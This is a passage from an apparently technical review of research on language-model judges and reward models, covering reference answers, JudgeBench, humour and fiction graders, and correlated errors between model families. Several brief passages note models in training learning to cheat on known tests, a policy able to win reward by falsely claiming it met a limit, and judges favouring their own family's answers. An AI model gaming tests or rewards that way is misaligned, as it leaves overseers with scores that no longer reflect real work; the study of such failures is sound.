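| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
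| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o agreed moderately with the experts on questions it could answer and very little on those it couldn't (0.16 ± 0.14). Every judge did worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly, though the drop was small for Yi, which graded poorly on both kinds of question. With an expert's reference answer, all five judges agreed reasonably well with the experts, even on questions they had answered incorrectly.

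The judges also chose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. On this task, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it could not. Kappa fell to 0.16 when GPT-4o's own wrong answer served as the reference, so making a judge answer first can entrench its mistake. Using the expert's reference instead raised kappa to 0.83.

A weak judge with a good reference can therefore beat a strong judge without one. Over all the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with the experts' references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without them. When the models answered the finance questions themselves, Qwen got 46% right and GPT-4o got 68%.

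Trained reward models did poorly as well. The study had the top five models from the first edition of RewardBench choose between right and wrong answers. Their kappas ranged from 0.24 to 0.44, which means they chose correctly in roughly 62% to 72% of pairs. The weakest did slightly worse than METEOR, a formula that scores an answer by how much its wording overlaps with the expert's reference.

### Solving and judging on JudgeBench

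Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a set of 350 pairs of answers designed to be hard to tell apart. The questions came from exams, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems, and a program can check their answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The researchers kept the questions that it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. They reasoned that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also struggle to tell right answers to it from wrong ones. Because both answers in a pair come from the same model, their style gives little indication of which is correct.

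Each judge sees a pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and gets no credit if its choice changes. The paper treats 50% as the score for guessing, but a judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. A scalar reward model gives an answer the same score in either position, so it would score 50% by guessing. This makes reward models look better than they should in comparison with prompted judges.

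In 2024 GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, 75.4%. OpenAI's o3-mini later scored 80.9% at its highest reasoning effort and 70.6% at its lowest. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.0% for the paper's own 30-billion-parameter reward model. It also reports scores by subject for another reward model, GRAM-R², which average about 85% when every pair counts equally. Judges have clearly improved, but GPT-4o wrote every answer in these pairs. A judge built in 2026 that can mark a 2024 model's work may still be unable to mark the work of a policy as strong as itself, which is what training usually requires.

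Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the questions that they judged. The results for three of them, in percent, were:

| Model | Mathematics: solved | Judged | Coding: solved | Judged | All subjects: solved | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

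The fourth, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 57.7% and judged 56.9% correctly. Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is highly correlated with the ability to solve. The totals are close, but they average over subjects with opposite results. The models judged better than they solved in mathematics, and much worse in coding. Gemini solved little more than a third of the mathematics questions but picked the right answer, in both orders, nearly two thirds of the time, so it was clearly able to grade work it could not have produced. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors are easier to spot in mathematics. A judge of code has to work out what a program would do without being able to run it.

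Totals for four models are also weaker evidence for the critics' argument than the split in *No Free Labels*, because only the split shows whether a judge misjudges answers to the same questions that it fails to solve.

### Hard questions or an ignorant judge?

Questions that GPT-4o gets wrong are usually hard, and may be hard for anyone to grade. A lower kappa on those questions could mostly reflect their difficulty rather than gaps in GPT-4o's own knowledge. Switching to a different judge of the same strength could help only with such gaps.

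The same judges graded the same answers well once they had expert reference answers, so the answers were not too muddled to grade. This doesn't show why grading was hard without the references, because a reference makes any question easier to grade, whatever made it hard.

Another result in *No Free Labels* controls better for question difficulty. Krumdick and colleagues looked only at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so at least one model of the time could solve each of them. Across the five judges, kappa without a reference was 0.56 where the judge had also answered correctly and 0.22 where it had not. However, difficulty still varies within that set, and GPT-4o, the strongest on the finance questions, contributes only to the higher figure. A better analysis would compare judges that solved a question with judges that didn't solve the same one. The study's data would allow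 this, because every judge graded the same answers.

JudgeBench contains a test that balances difficulty better. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from questions to which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both correct and incorrect answers, then had both models judge both sets.

| Judge | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
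| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude's pairs were harder than GPT-4o's for both judges, slightly for GPT-4o and much more for Claude. The two judges average 50.7% on their own pairs and 59.1% on each other's. Each judge and each set counts once in both averages, so neither the general difficulty of a set nor the general skill of a judge can explain the gap of about eight points. Some of the difficulty is therefore specific to the judge. The gap is about three times its standard error, but it comes from only two models, and GPT-4o did better on its own pairs than on Claude's. The gap also doesn't show whether the judges lacked knowledge about the questions or found their own kind of wrong answer convincing, though either is harmful for a policy that scores itself.

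In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise find that a model's ability to reason is closely related to its ability to judge, especially in mathematics and coding. But they also describe an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which reward models trained only on easier mathematics problems helped to choose among answers to harder ones. Weighting the candidate answers' votes by the reward models' scores beat a simple majority vote by 8% to 10%. The ability to solve a question is therefore a good predictor of the ability to grade it, but not a requirement for it.

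### What the mistakes consist of

A low score doesn't show why a judge went wrong, so *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a sample of mistakes. The researchers, from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, studied their own judge, DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters. It writes criteria suited to the question, criticises each answer against them, and then gives scores from 1 to 10.

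They drew ten wrong verdicts at random from each benchmark and sorted them by hand. The main causes were answers too complex for the model to judge, tasks it does badly, such as counting and pattern matching, and a lack of expert knowledge. The model's criteria were usually sound, although it sometimes weighted them wrongly. In most of these failures, it could not tell whether the answer met the criteria. Ten mistakes per benchmark is a small sample, but the pattern is what the critics would predict.

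Some of the benchmarks' labels are doubtful too. In one case the paper presents as a failure, a user complains that a list of cryptocurrency prices is wrong. One reply admits that it has no live data and explains where to look. The other apologises and supplies a new list of "real-time" prices. The reward model preferred the honest reply, 7 to 5, but the benchmark labels the reply with new prices as better. The model's choice seems right to me, and many readers would agree, but in its critique it described the second reply's prices as accurate, which it had no means of checking.

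The same study compared ways of helping the judge on a benchmark of answers known to be right or wrong. DeepSeek-GRM alone chose correctly 59.8% of the time. Combining 32 of its assessments raised this to 60.4%, and using another model to filter out poor assessments raised it to 64.7%. Giving it a reference answer raised it to 91.6%. This judge gained far more from seeing the answer than from having its assessments combined or filtered, which is evidence against the view that a judge already has the knowledge and only needs better prompting. The evidence isn't conclusive, because o3-mini gained ten points on JudgeBench from longer reasoning alone.

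### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can also choose the better answer without noticing what makes it better. Wang and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how often this happens. They took comparisons in which human annotators had explained their choices, and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points. Nineteen models then judged the same pairs and listed five reasons for each judgment. Another model counted how many of the annotators' points appeared in each list, matching each reason to at most one point.

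In one comparison, the user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for an app called Tips. Response A left out the app's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 cited both faults and preferred Response B. The smaller o3-mini also preferred B, but the reasons it gave were B's "Under 100 Characters" heading, emoji and clearly labelled options. o3 matched three of the annotators' four points, and o3-mini matched none. Over the whole test, the two models chose the annotators' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini gave almost 50% fewer of the annotators' reasons.

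These two judges would score the same on a test of their verdicts, but they would train a policy differently. With o3-mini as the reward model, a policy could earn a high score by claiming it had kept to the limit, whether or not it had.

Even the strongest models recovered only about 40% of the annotators' points. This doesn't mean that 60% of their reasoning was wrong, because annotators listed between three and seven points, which a judge's five reasons could not always cover. Judges also got no credit for finding real faults the annotators had missed. The paper calls the problem "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model behaving well in training as a strategy. Nothing in these experiments suggests a strategy, and models that learn only from verdicts pick up whatever cues predict those verdicts.

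Training a reward model on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. The share of annotators' points that it recovered fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and one-sided praise, where the model praises one answer without comparing it to the other, rose from 17.8% of its reasons to 62.0%. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only if its verdict was correct, and in proportion to how well its reasons matched the annotators', the share rose to 37.2% and one-sided praise almost vanished. Their larger model was also more accurate on JudgeBench with this reward, at 82.0% compared with 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone.

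The policy trained with the better reward model scored 69.1% on a creative-writing benchmark graded by a language model, compared with 62.0% for the policy trained with the verdict-only reward model. Human explanations seem to add something that preferences alone lack. However, the reasons improved much less on creative writing, where the share of annotators' points they covered rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%.

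### Proofs and other long arguments

A proof question states the conclusion in advance, so a grader has no final answer to match and must check each step. A reference proof helps less than a reference answer does for a lease calculation, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may share very few lines.

Checking only the final answer misses errors in the reasoning. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues describes a comparison by Uesato and colleagues in which reward models chose among candidate solutions to school arithmetic problems. Models that scored whole solutions and models that scored every step produced nearly the same rate of wrong final answers, 14.8% and 14.1%, but scoring every step reduced errors in the intermediate steps from 4.4% to 3.5%. That difference is minor in arithmetic, but a single false step invalidates a proof. The survey also reports that step-scoring models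 trained on routine mathematics become less accurate on competition problems, where a grader of proofs would be most useful.

Graders also report errors that aren't there. Liu, Wang and colleagues give an example with two short programs meant to compute a sequence of numbers. One is correct, and the other adds an extra term at every odd position. In one of three attempts, DeepSeek-GRM marked both programs as containing a mistake and gave each a score of 8. The other two attempts identified the real fault. A second model, trained to recognise sound critiques, scored the mistaken critique −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7.

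Rewarding a verifier only for the correct mark does not discourage it from inventing flaws, because it gets the same reward for a made-up flaw as for a real one whenever the work deserves a low mark. DeepSeekMath-V2, a system for mathematical reasoning, addresses this with a meta-verifier, which Wang and colleagues describe as a model that checks the verifier's findings and penalises made-up defects. Checking one named flaw should be easier than searching a whole proof for unknown ones. But the meta-verifier is also a language model, and if it shares the verifier's misconception about a step, it will approve the mistaken criticism.

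*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but all of them failed the practical part, which requires a written judgment on a case. Model graders often disagreed with the official examining committee about those judgments. This was a single exam in a specialised field, but it shows that doing well on questions with a fixed answer is weak evidence that a model can mark an argument.

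### Replacing the judge's understanding

Expert references work because they let a judge grade an answer by comparing it with the reference. They are expensive, but references don't have to come from experts. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on the questions GPT-4o could answer, using its answers as references worked almost as well as using the experts' once people had confirmed that GPT-4o's were correct (a kappa of 0.61, against 0.69 for the experts').

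The references must be correct, however. When judges received expert references altered to contain a mistake, kappa fell to 0.21, well below the 0.46 they reached with no reference. GPT-4o sometimes noticed and overruled the bad reference, but judges mostly followed it. Such mistakes occur in practice. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 in mathematics and reasoning were wrong or reached the right result by invalid steps. One made a sign error and gave the area of a triangle as zero instead of 3. A reward model that followed that reference would penalise the policy for getting the area right.

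A unit test can check code without a judge by running the program on an input whose correct output is known. For the two programs that confused DeepSeek-GRM, a single test identifies the faulty one. The first four numbers should be 1, 3, 2 and 8, but the faulty program gives 11 instead of 8. The understanding of the sequence comes from the person who wrote the test, not from the computer that runs it.

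Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include, and the survey notes that models in training have learned to cheat on known tests. Tests also can't establish that a program does what the user wanted. Even a simple match against an answer key can go wrong. While building JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that their automatic checkers had rejected correct answers over small differences in format, and they had to filter those cases out.

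Proof assistants such as Lean go further because they don't rely on a reader's opinion. The author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement, as written, doesn't mean what the original did. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another rounds down, so 1/2 equals 0, and a careless translation of an ordinary statement about halves may lead to a valid proof of something else. Checking that the two statements match takes mathematical understanding, so a human or a language model still has to do part of the work. Translating a long argument is also laborious, and many arguments have no formal version. For example, no formal language can express whether a legal judgment weighs the evidence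 fairly, so its grader has to understand the case.

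## Tests of judges on jokes and fiction

People differ in what they find funny, so no expert can write a reference answer for a joke. A label on a pair of jokes records which one a single reader or a few readers preferred. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, treat such labels as samples from an audience's preferences, not as objective truth. A judge's accuracy on them depends on the audience as well as the judge, so it means little unless we know how well people predict each other's choices.

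### How well a perfect judge could do

Suppose that in every pair a share $p$ of the audience prefers the more popular joke, and that a judge picks the more popular joke in a share $q$ of pairs. The judge then agrees with a randomly chosen member of the audience with probability

$$a = qp + (1-q)(1-p).$$

A judge that always picks the more popular joke has $q = 1$ and agrees with probability $p$. No judge can do better without knowing which member it will be compared with. Two members chosen at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The same score of 60% then means different things for a divided audience and a united one:

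| | Audience split 65 to 35 | Audience split 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible agreement with one member | 65% | 90% |
| Agreement between two members | 54.5% | 82% |
| How often a judge with 60% agreement picks the more popular joke | 83% | 62.5% |

In the divided audience, a judge with 60% agreement predicts a member's choice better than another member's taste would. The same judge does far worse than any ordinary member in the united audience, where it picks the more popular joke only slightly more often than chance.

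Pooling votes raises the highest accuracy a judge can reach. If three members of the divided audience vote on each pair, their majority favours the more popular joke about 72% of the time, so a perfect judge would match about 72% of the majority votes. With hundreds of voters, it would match nearly all of them. Accuracy scores measured against single votes, small panels and large crowds are therefore not comparable.

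### Sixty pairs and three annotators

For *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to rank jokes for a training set and compared its judgments with people's. Three Master's students each chose the funnier joke in 60 curated pairs, without knowing which models had written them. The judge matched the students' majority vote on 58.3% of the pairs. Ajayi and Mitra call this well above chance, but with only 60 pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 70%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

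The paper also reports human agreement of 31.7%, the share of joke pairs on which all three students chose the same joke. Chance would give 25%. Two students agreed more often, about 54% of the time on average, because two of the three still agreed whenever the vote was split. The judge agreed with individual votes 52.4% of the time. It predicted a student's choice almost as well as another student did, but neither did much better than the 50% expected by chance.

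These students resemble the divided audience in the table, for which a perfect judge would match about 72% of three-person majorities. The top of the confidence interval is close to 72%, so 60 pairs are too few to distinguish a useless judge from a nearly perfect one. A wider audience might agree even less, because Ajayi and Mitra picked these three from twelve candidates partly for agreeing with one another on a qualifying test. But Ajayi and Mitra also describe both jokes in each pair as good, and people would probably agree more about jokes that differed more in quality.

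### HumorRank's search for a usable judge

In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) also built a leaderboard of models that write jokes, and tried several kinds of judge for it. They concluded that no language model reliably evaluates humour by default.

The first method to fail was giving each joke a score. Llama 3.3 70B rated about a dozen jokes on each of roughly a thousand news headlines, and its ratings clustered around a few values whatever the scale. When it rated four aspects of each joke from 1 to 5, 88.5% of the combined scores were exactly 70 out of 100, and all the jokes tied on 30.8% of the headlines. On a scale from 1 to 20, 82.7% of the scores fell between 13 and 16. On a scale from 0 to 100, fifteen jokes about whether body wipes work got only six different scores. Two rambling jokes of more than 160 words got 87, while a shorter one about experts who "weigh in" by standing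 on a scale got 62.

Bunched scores are a particular problem for a reward model because a policy learns slowly from them, as Razin and colleagues proved. When every joke for a headline gets the same score, the policy learns nothing about which joke is better.

Ajayi and Mitra therefore switched to comparisons. Nine models each wrote a joke for the same prompt, and the judge saw two at a time. It gave a brief reason, chose a winner or declared a tie, and tagged what had worked or failed, such as wordplay or a weak punchline. The researchers swapped the order of the jokes across comparisons, then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into one rating per model.

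A different problem arose in comparisons, where some judges favoured their own jokes. The paper reports how often each judge chose its own joke over a rival's, but a model that writes better jokes should win more often even with an unbiased judge. As a rough check, the last column of this table gives each model's win rate with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge.

| Model | Duels won when it judged its own jokes | Duels won when Llama 3.3 70B judged |
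|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | about 75% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 57.5% | 45.0% |

GPT-5's preference for its own jokes hardly counts as bias, because Llama's preference for them was almost as strong. The evidence of bias is stronger for Gemini and GPT-OSS. However, all the figures in the middle column come from five or ten headlines, while those in the last column come from 300.

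For the leaderboard, the researchers kept Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as judges because neither showed a strong bias of this kind. Llama ranked its own jokes eighth out of nine. Both may still slightly favour their own families. On both sets of prompts, each judge gave models from its own family a win rate one to four points higher than the other judge did.

The two judges put 34 of the 36 possible pairs of models in the same order. This shows that the ranking is stable, which is weaker than showing that people would agree with it, because two judges with the same unusual taste would also produce a stable ranking. To check against people, three students compared the jokes in 90 pairs. The paper measures agreement by Krippendorff's alpha,

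$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.42 among the three students and between 0.43 and 0.46 for Llama paired with each student.

These moderate-looking values could reflect very little real agreement because of how the researchers coded the votes. They recorded each vote as the name of the winning model, which makes chance agreement look rarer than it is. If nine names appear equally often, the formula for alpha assumes that two random votes would differ eight times in nine. But only two models can win in any one pair, so two people tossing coins would differ only half the time. Their alpha would be $1 - 0.5/0.889$, or about 0.44. This figure is approximate, because the names did not appear equally often and the students could also declare ties. The comparison between Llama and the students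 is still informative, because the researchers coded both in the same way. Llama agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other.

### Offensive jokes and whose taste counts

A judge may also have a consistent preference that some audiences share and others reject. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) looked for such a preference by having six open models complete 10,000 jokes from Reddit. They chose jokes with neutral set-ups and original punchlines that relied on stereotypes, so any stereotype in a completion came from the model.

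Two judges rated the results. One was a small model trained to predict Reddit votes. It gave jokes without stereotypes an average score of 0.834 and strongly stereotyped ones 0.891. The other was a prompted language model that labelled each joke "not funny", "amusing" or "hilarious". It called 68.7% of the jokes without stereotypes hilarious, compared with 80.9% of the strongly stereotyped ones. It also gave that label to 62.1% of harmless jokes, 90.5% of mildly toxic ones and 83.0% of severely toxic ones.

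The correlations behind these figures are weak, about 0.10 between the prompted judge's humour labels and stereotypes and 0.21 between its humour labels and toxicity. Dogra and colleagues compared different punchlines to the same set-up, and they suggest on that basis that the stereotype itself raises the score. But a stereotyped punchline may also differ in other ways that affect the score, such as being shorter or more like a finished joke. The toxicity results are even less secure, because the two toxicity detectors disagreed widely. One flagged 71% of the models' ordinary completions and the other 35%. In a separate test on satire, the detector flagged more than 80% of the original, serious news headlines.

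That test used satirical headlines that people had already rated for funniness. Among GPT-4's headlines, 20.5% of those people found funny contained stereotypes, compared with 9.1% of the rest. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Toxicity was slightly higher in the funny headlines for two models and lower for the third. The percentages imply fewer than 100 headlines per model, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

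If some people do find stereotyped jokes funnier, a judge that rewards such jokes may be correctly predicting its audience's reactions. A scorer trained on Reddit votes is supposed to reproduce Reddit users' tastes, including those a developer would not want a policy to learn. In that case the developer would have to choose a different audience or add a separate penalty for offensive content, because a more capable judge would not solve the problem.

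### Learning an audience's taste from labels

The clearest evidence that labels help comes from Tikhonov and Ivanov's entry in a 2026 competition for joke-writing programs. The system generated 50 jokes per prompt and used a small preference model to choose among them. The model's training data included 2,543 comparisons of generated one-liners, made by visitors to the researchers' website.

To build the preference model, the researchers first asked a language model to list differences between the two jokes in each training pair. They grouped several thousand of these differences into 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration, dark humour and a clear punchline. For each new pair, a language model decided which joke showed more of each feature. The researchers then fitted a simple regression to the human choices to set the weight of each feature.

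They tested the method on Reddit votes, judgments by paid assessors and the comparisons from their own site, leaving out pairs that visitors had called equally good or equally bad. As a baseline, they asked a language model which joke was better without giving it a list of features. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each method predicted.

| Audience | Untrained judge | Trained, scoring one joke at a time | Trained, comparing two jokes |
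|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit voters | 41 | 63 | 83 |
| Paid assessors | 32 | 58 | 64 |
| Website visitors | 37 | 45 | 77 |

Comparing jokes worked better than scoring them separately, as it had in *HumorRank*. The untrained judge's results are strange, because random guessing should be right about half the time. Reversing its choices for the paid assessors would give 68%, better than the trained model. The untrained judge may have consistently preferred jokes that people disliked, or the scoring may have counted ties and unusable replies as errors. The paper's main discussion doesn't explain the results, so the size of the improvement over this baseline is unreliable, though the trained model's accuracy doesn't depend on the baseline.

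Tastes carried over only partly from one audience to another. A model trained on Reddit votes predicted the other two audiences' choices 52% and 51% of the time, which is close to guessing. A model trained on the paid assessors' choices predicted website visitors' choices 66% of the time and Reddit's 72% of the time, but the assessors' own only 64% of the time. This is most likely because the assessors' choices were noisier, and so harder for any judge to predict.

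The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish in a contest judged by people. This is encouraging for trained selection, but the system also used strong models to write the jokes, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, asked whether a model can predict a taste that differs from its own. In Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence on one card with a phrase from another, and a judge picks the funniest result. The researchers used a family edition with 11 sentences and 32 phrases. They had GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 choose between pairs of phrases, showing each pair in both orders, and repeated the choices until only stable preferences remained. They kept 244 cases in which the two models always preferred opposite phrases.

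Claude then had to predict GPT-4o's choice in 147 of these cases. The remaining 97 served as examples.

| What Claude received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A request to choose the funnier phrase | 0.7% |
| An instruction to predict an unnamed judge's choice | 19.0% |
| The same, with GPT-4o named as the judge | 25.9% |
| 97 of GPT-4o's past choices | 72.8% |
| The same choices with GPT-4o's reasons | 82.3% |

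Instructions alone barely moved Claude away from its own preference, but examples of GPT-4o's choices did in most cases. Adding GPT-4o's reasons helped further, which suggests that they contained information about its taste that the choices alone did not.

However, the design allows a simpler explanation. In every example and test case, GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about which phrase was funnier. Claude could have scored almost perfectly by learning to reverse its own choice, without modelling GPT-4o's preferences. The same 32 phrases also appeared in the examples and the tests, so Claude could have learned which phrases GPT-4o tended to favour. Including cases where the two models agreed, and testing on new phrases, would rule out both shortcuts.

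No people took part, so the study doesn't show that examples would help Claude predict a human audience. Winter and Lakhany cite *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), an earlier study that used the same game. In that study, models matched human players' choices more often than chance, but the agreement was modest.

### Fiction

Fiction adds a difficulty because one story can be better than another for reasons that have little to do with taste. It may be longer, follow the prompt more closely or contain fewer mistakes. A judge that detects these differences can score well without recognising good writing.

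*LitBench* (2025) collected pairs of stories written and voted on by Reddit users. It trained reward models on about 44,000 pairs and tested them on 2,480 others, adjusted to remove biases in the votes. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the human preference on 73% of pairs. Trained scalar and generative reward models both reached 78%, so training on human preferences did improve on a capable judge, but by much less than the results on jokes would suggest.

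*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced a stricter test, WritingPreferenceBench. It contains 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese across eight genres, with the texts in each pair matched for correctness and length. Scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and untrained judges 53.9%, both close to guessing. Generative reward models that reasoned before choosing reached 81.8%. The human choices were therefore predictable enough for some models to get most of them right, so the low scores did not reflect a ceiling.

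The two benchmarks conflict less than their scores suggest. *LitBench* used votes from a large community, and its 73% is the best untrained judge's score, not an average. The low scores on WritingPreferenceBench suggest that much of the usual accuracy of scalar reward models comes from spotting errors and differences in length. But the benchmark cannot show whether generative reward models did better because they wrote out their reasoning or because of how their developers trained them to judge.

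Scores also varied widely by genre, with individual models ranging from 18.2% to 81.8%. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, although one would expect them to if general capability were the main limit.

### Why judges and audiences disagree

Critics argue that the judge fails because it does not understand the joke. The most direct test is to ask it to explain the joke. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) had models explain cartoon captions and marked each explanation against the elements that experts considered essential. Progress in scientific and mathematical reasoning carried over to this task, and models trained to reason only on such subjects did well. Failure to understand jokes is therefore a less convincing explanation for strong recent models than for small ones. It could still apply to jokes that depend on local knowledge or the performer's delivery.

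A critic can explain a pun perfectly without knowing whether people will laugh, since the audience may have heard it many times before. Similarly, the reasons Llama gives in *HumorRank* can correctly identify the wordplay in both jokes even when it picks the one that people like less.

A judge may also understand the joke but have different tastes from the audience. The 17-feature model gives this some support. It uses a language model only to identify features, and human labels only to set their weights. Since it predicted up to 83% of choices, the language model must already have recognised much of what mattered to the audience. A few thousand comparisons were enough to set the weights, which fits the view that a model learns from labels which of its existing distinctions people care about.

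The experiment doesn't isolate taste, though, because the trained model had both the list of 17 features and the learned weights, and the untrained baseline had neither. Some of the improvement may have come from the list alone. Giving the baseline the list without the weights would separate their effects.

Finally, the prompt may fail to draw out what the model knows. The format of the question clearly matters, since the judge that gave most jokes a score of 70 could choose between them when it saw two at once. More reasoning did not always help. An early *HumorRank* prompt that encouraged long reasoning led to ties in about 62% of comparisons, and Ajayi and Mitra got fewer ties by telling the judge to trust its first impression. But fewer ties don't necessarily mean more accurate choices, and the paper doesn't report whether the long-reasoning judge agreed better with people when it did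 choose.

A judge also can't learn from a better prompt which audience it is supposed to predict. Claude correctly predicted GPT-4o's choices only a quarter of the time when it knew the judge's name, and nearly three quarters of the time when it saw past choices. Even allowing for the shortcuts in that experiment, the examples gave Claude information that the instruction did not. Examples would probably help with human audiences too, since a model can't infer their tastes from a request to pick the funnier joke. But in creative writing, training Wang and colleagues' reward model on people's reasons as well as their choices barely improved the reasons it gave. A judge may therefore learn to predict an audience without learning much about the reasons for its tastes.

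## How often models share the same mistakes

The grading tests measure how often judges make mistakes, but the critics also claim that a reward model from the policy's own family makes mistakes on the same questions as the policy. Researchers can check this by giving many models the same questions and counting how often they get the same ones wrong. The counts are easy to misread, because two accurate models agree most of the time by both being right.

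### Measuring similarity beyond chance

Any two accurate models look similar when measured by raw agreement, even if their errors are independent. If each answers 90% of questions correctly, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on another 1%, so they will agree on correctness 82% of the time. If each were 50% accurate, they would agree only half the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with the expected agreement taken from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

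$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Zero means that the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and one is the maximum. For a set $D$ of multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement is

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \sum_{i} p_1(o_i)\, p_2(o_i),$$

where $p_1(o_i)$ and $p_2(o_i)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o_i$. This is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

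$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\cdot \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{n_x - 1},$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $n_x$ is the number of options. The second term assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

If two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option, their expected agreement is $0.81 + 0.01/3 \approx 0.813$. Unrelated models would both miss about one question. If these two both miss five and choose the same wrong option each time, they are both right on 85 questions and give the same answer to 90, so CAPA is $(0.90 - 0.813)/(1 - 0.813) \approx 0.46$. If they choose different wrong options on those five, CAPA drops to 0.20. Error consistency, an older measure that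 records only whether each model was right, is 0.44 in both cases.

A reward model that would get a question wrong may still reject the policy's wrong answer if its own would be different, but it is likely to accept the answer if it would make the same mistake.

Using probabilities also avoids exaggerating the difference between models that are nearly undecided. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are almost identical. CAPA counts this as an agreement of about 0.50 instead of zero.

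### Judges give higher marks to similar models

Goel and colleagues had nine open models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 fields. Each of the 39 models answered every question twice, once with the multiple-choice options and once without. They computed the similarity scores and true accuracy from the multiple-choice answers. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

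Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble a capable judge. Partial correlations, which control for the evaluated model's accuracy, ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for three of the other judges. Squaring these figures suggests that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy doesn't explain.

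In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. The judge's marks were therefore 30 points too high for the model from its own family and 16 points too high for the Llama model, which reversed their ranking.

A judge can show this preference without recognising that an answer came from a related model. Without a reference answer, it can only compare answers with its own knowledge, so it tends to accept errors that it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of each company's most accurate model as the key for marking other models. This overrated models less accurate than the model that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because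 wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, as the analysis by Dorner and colleagues predicts.

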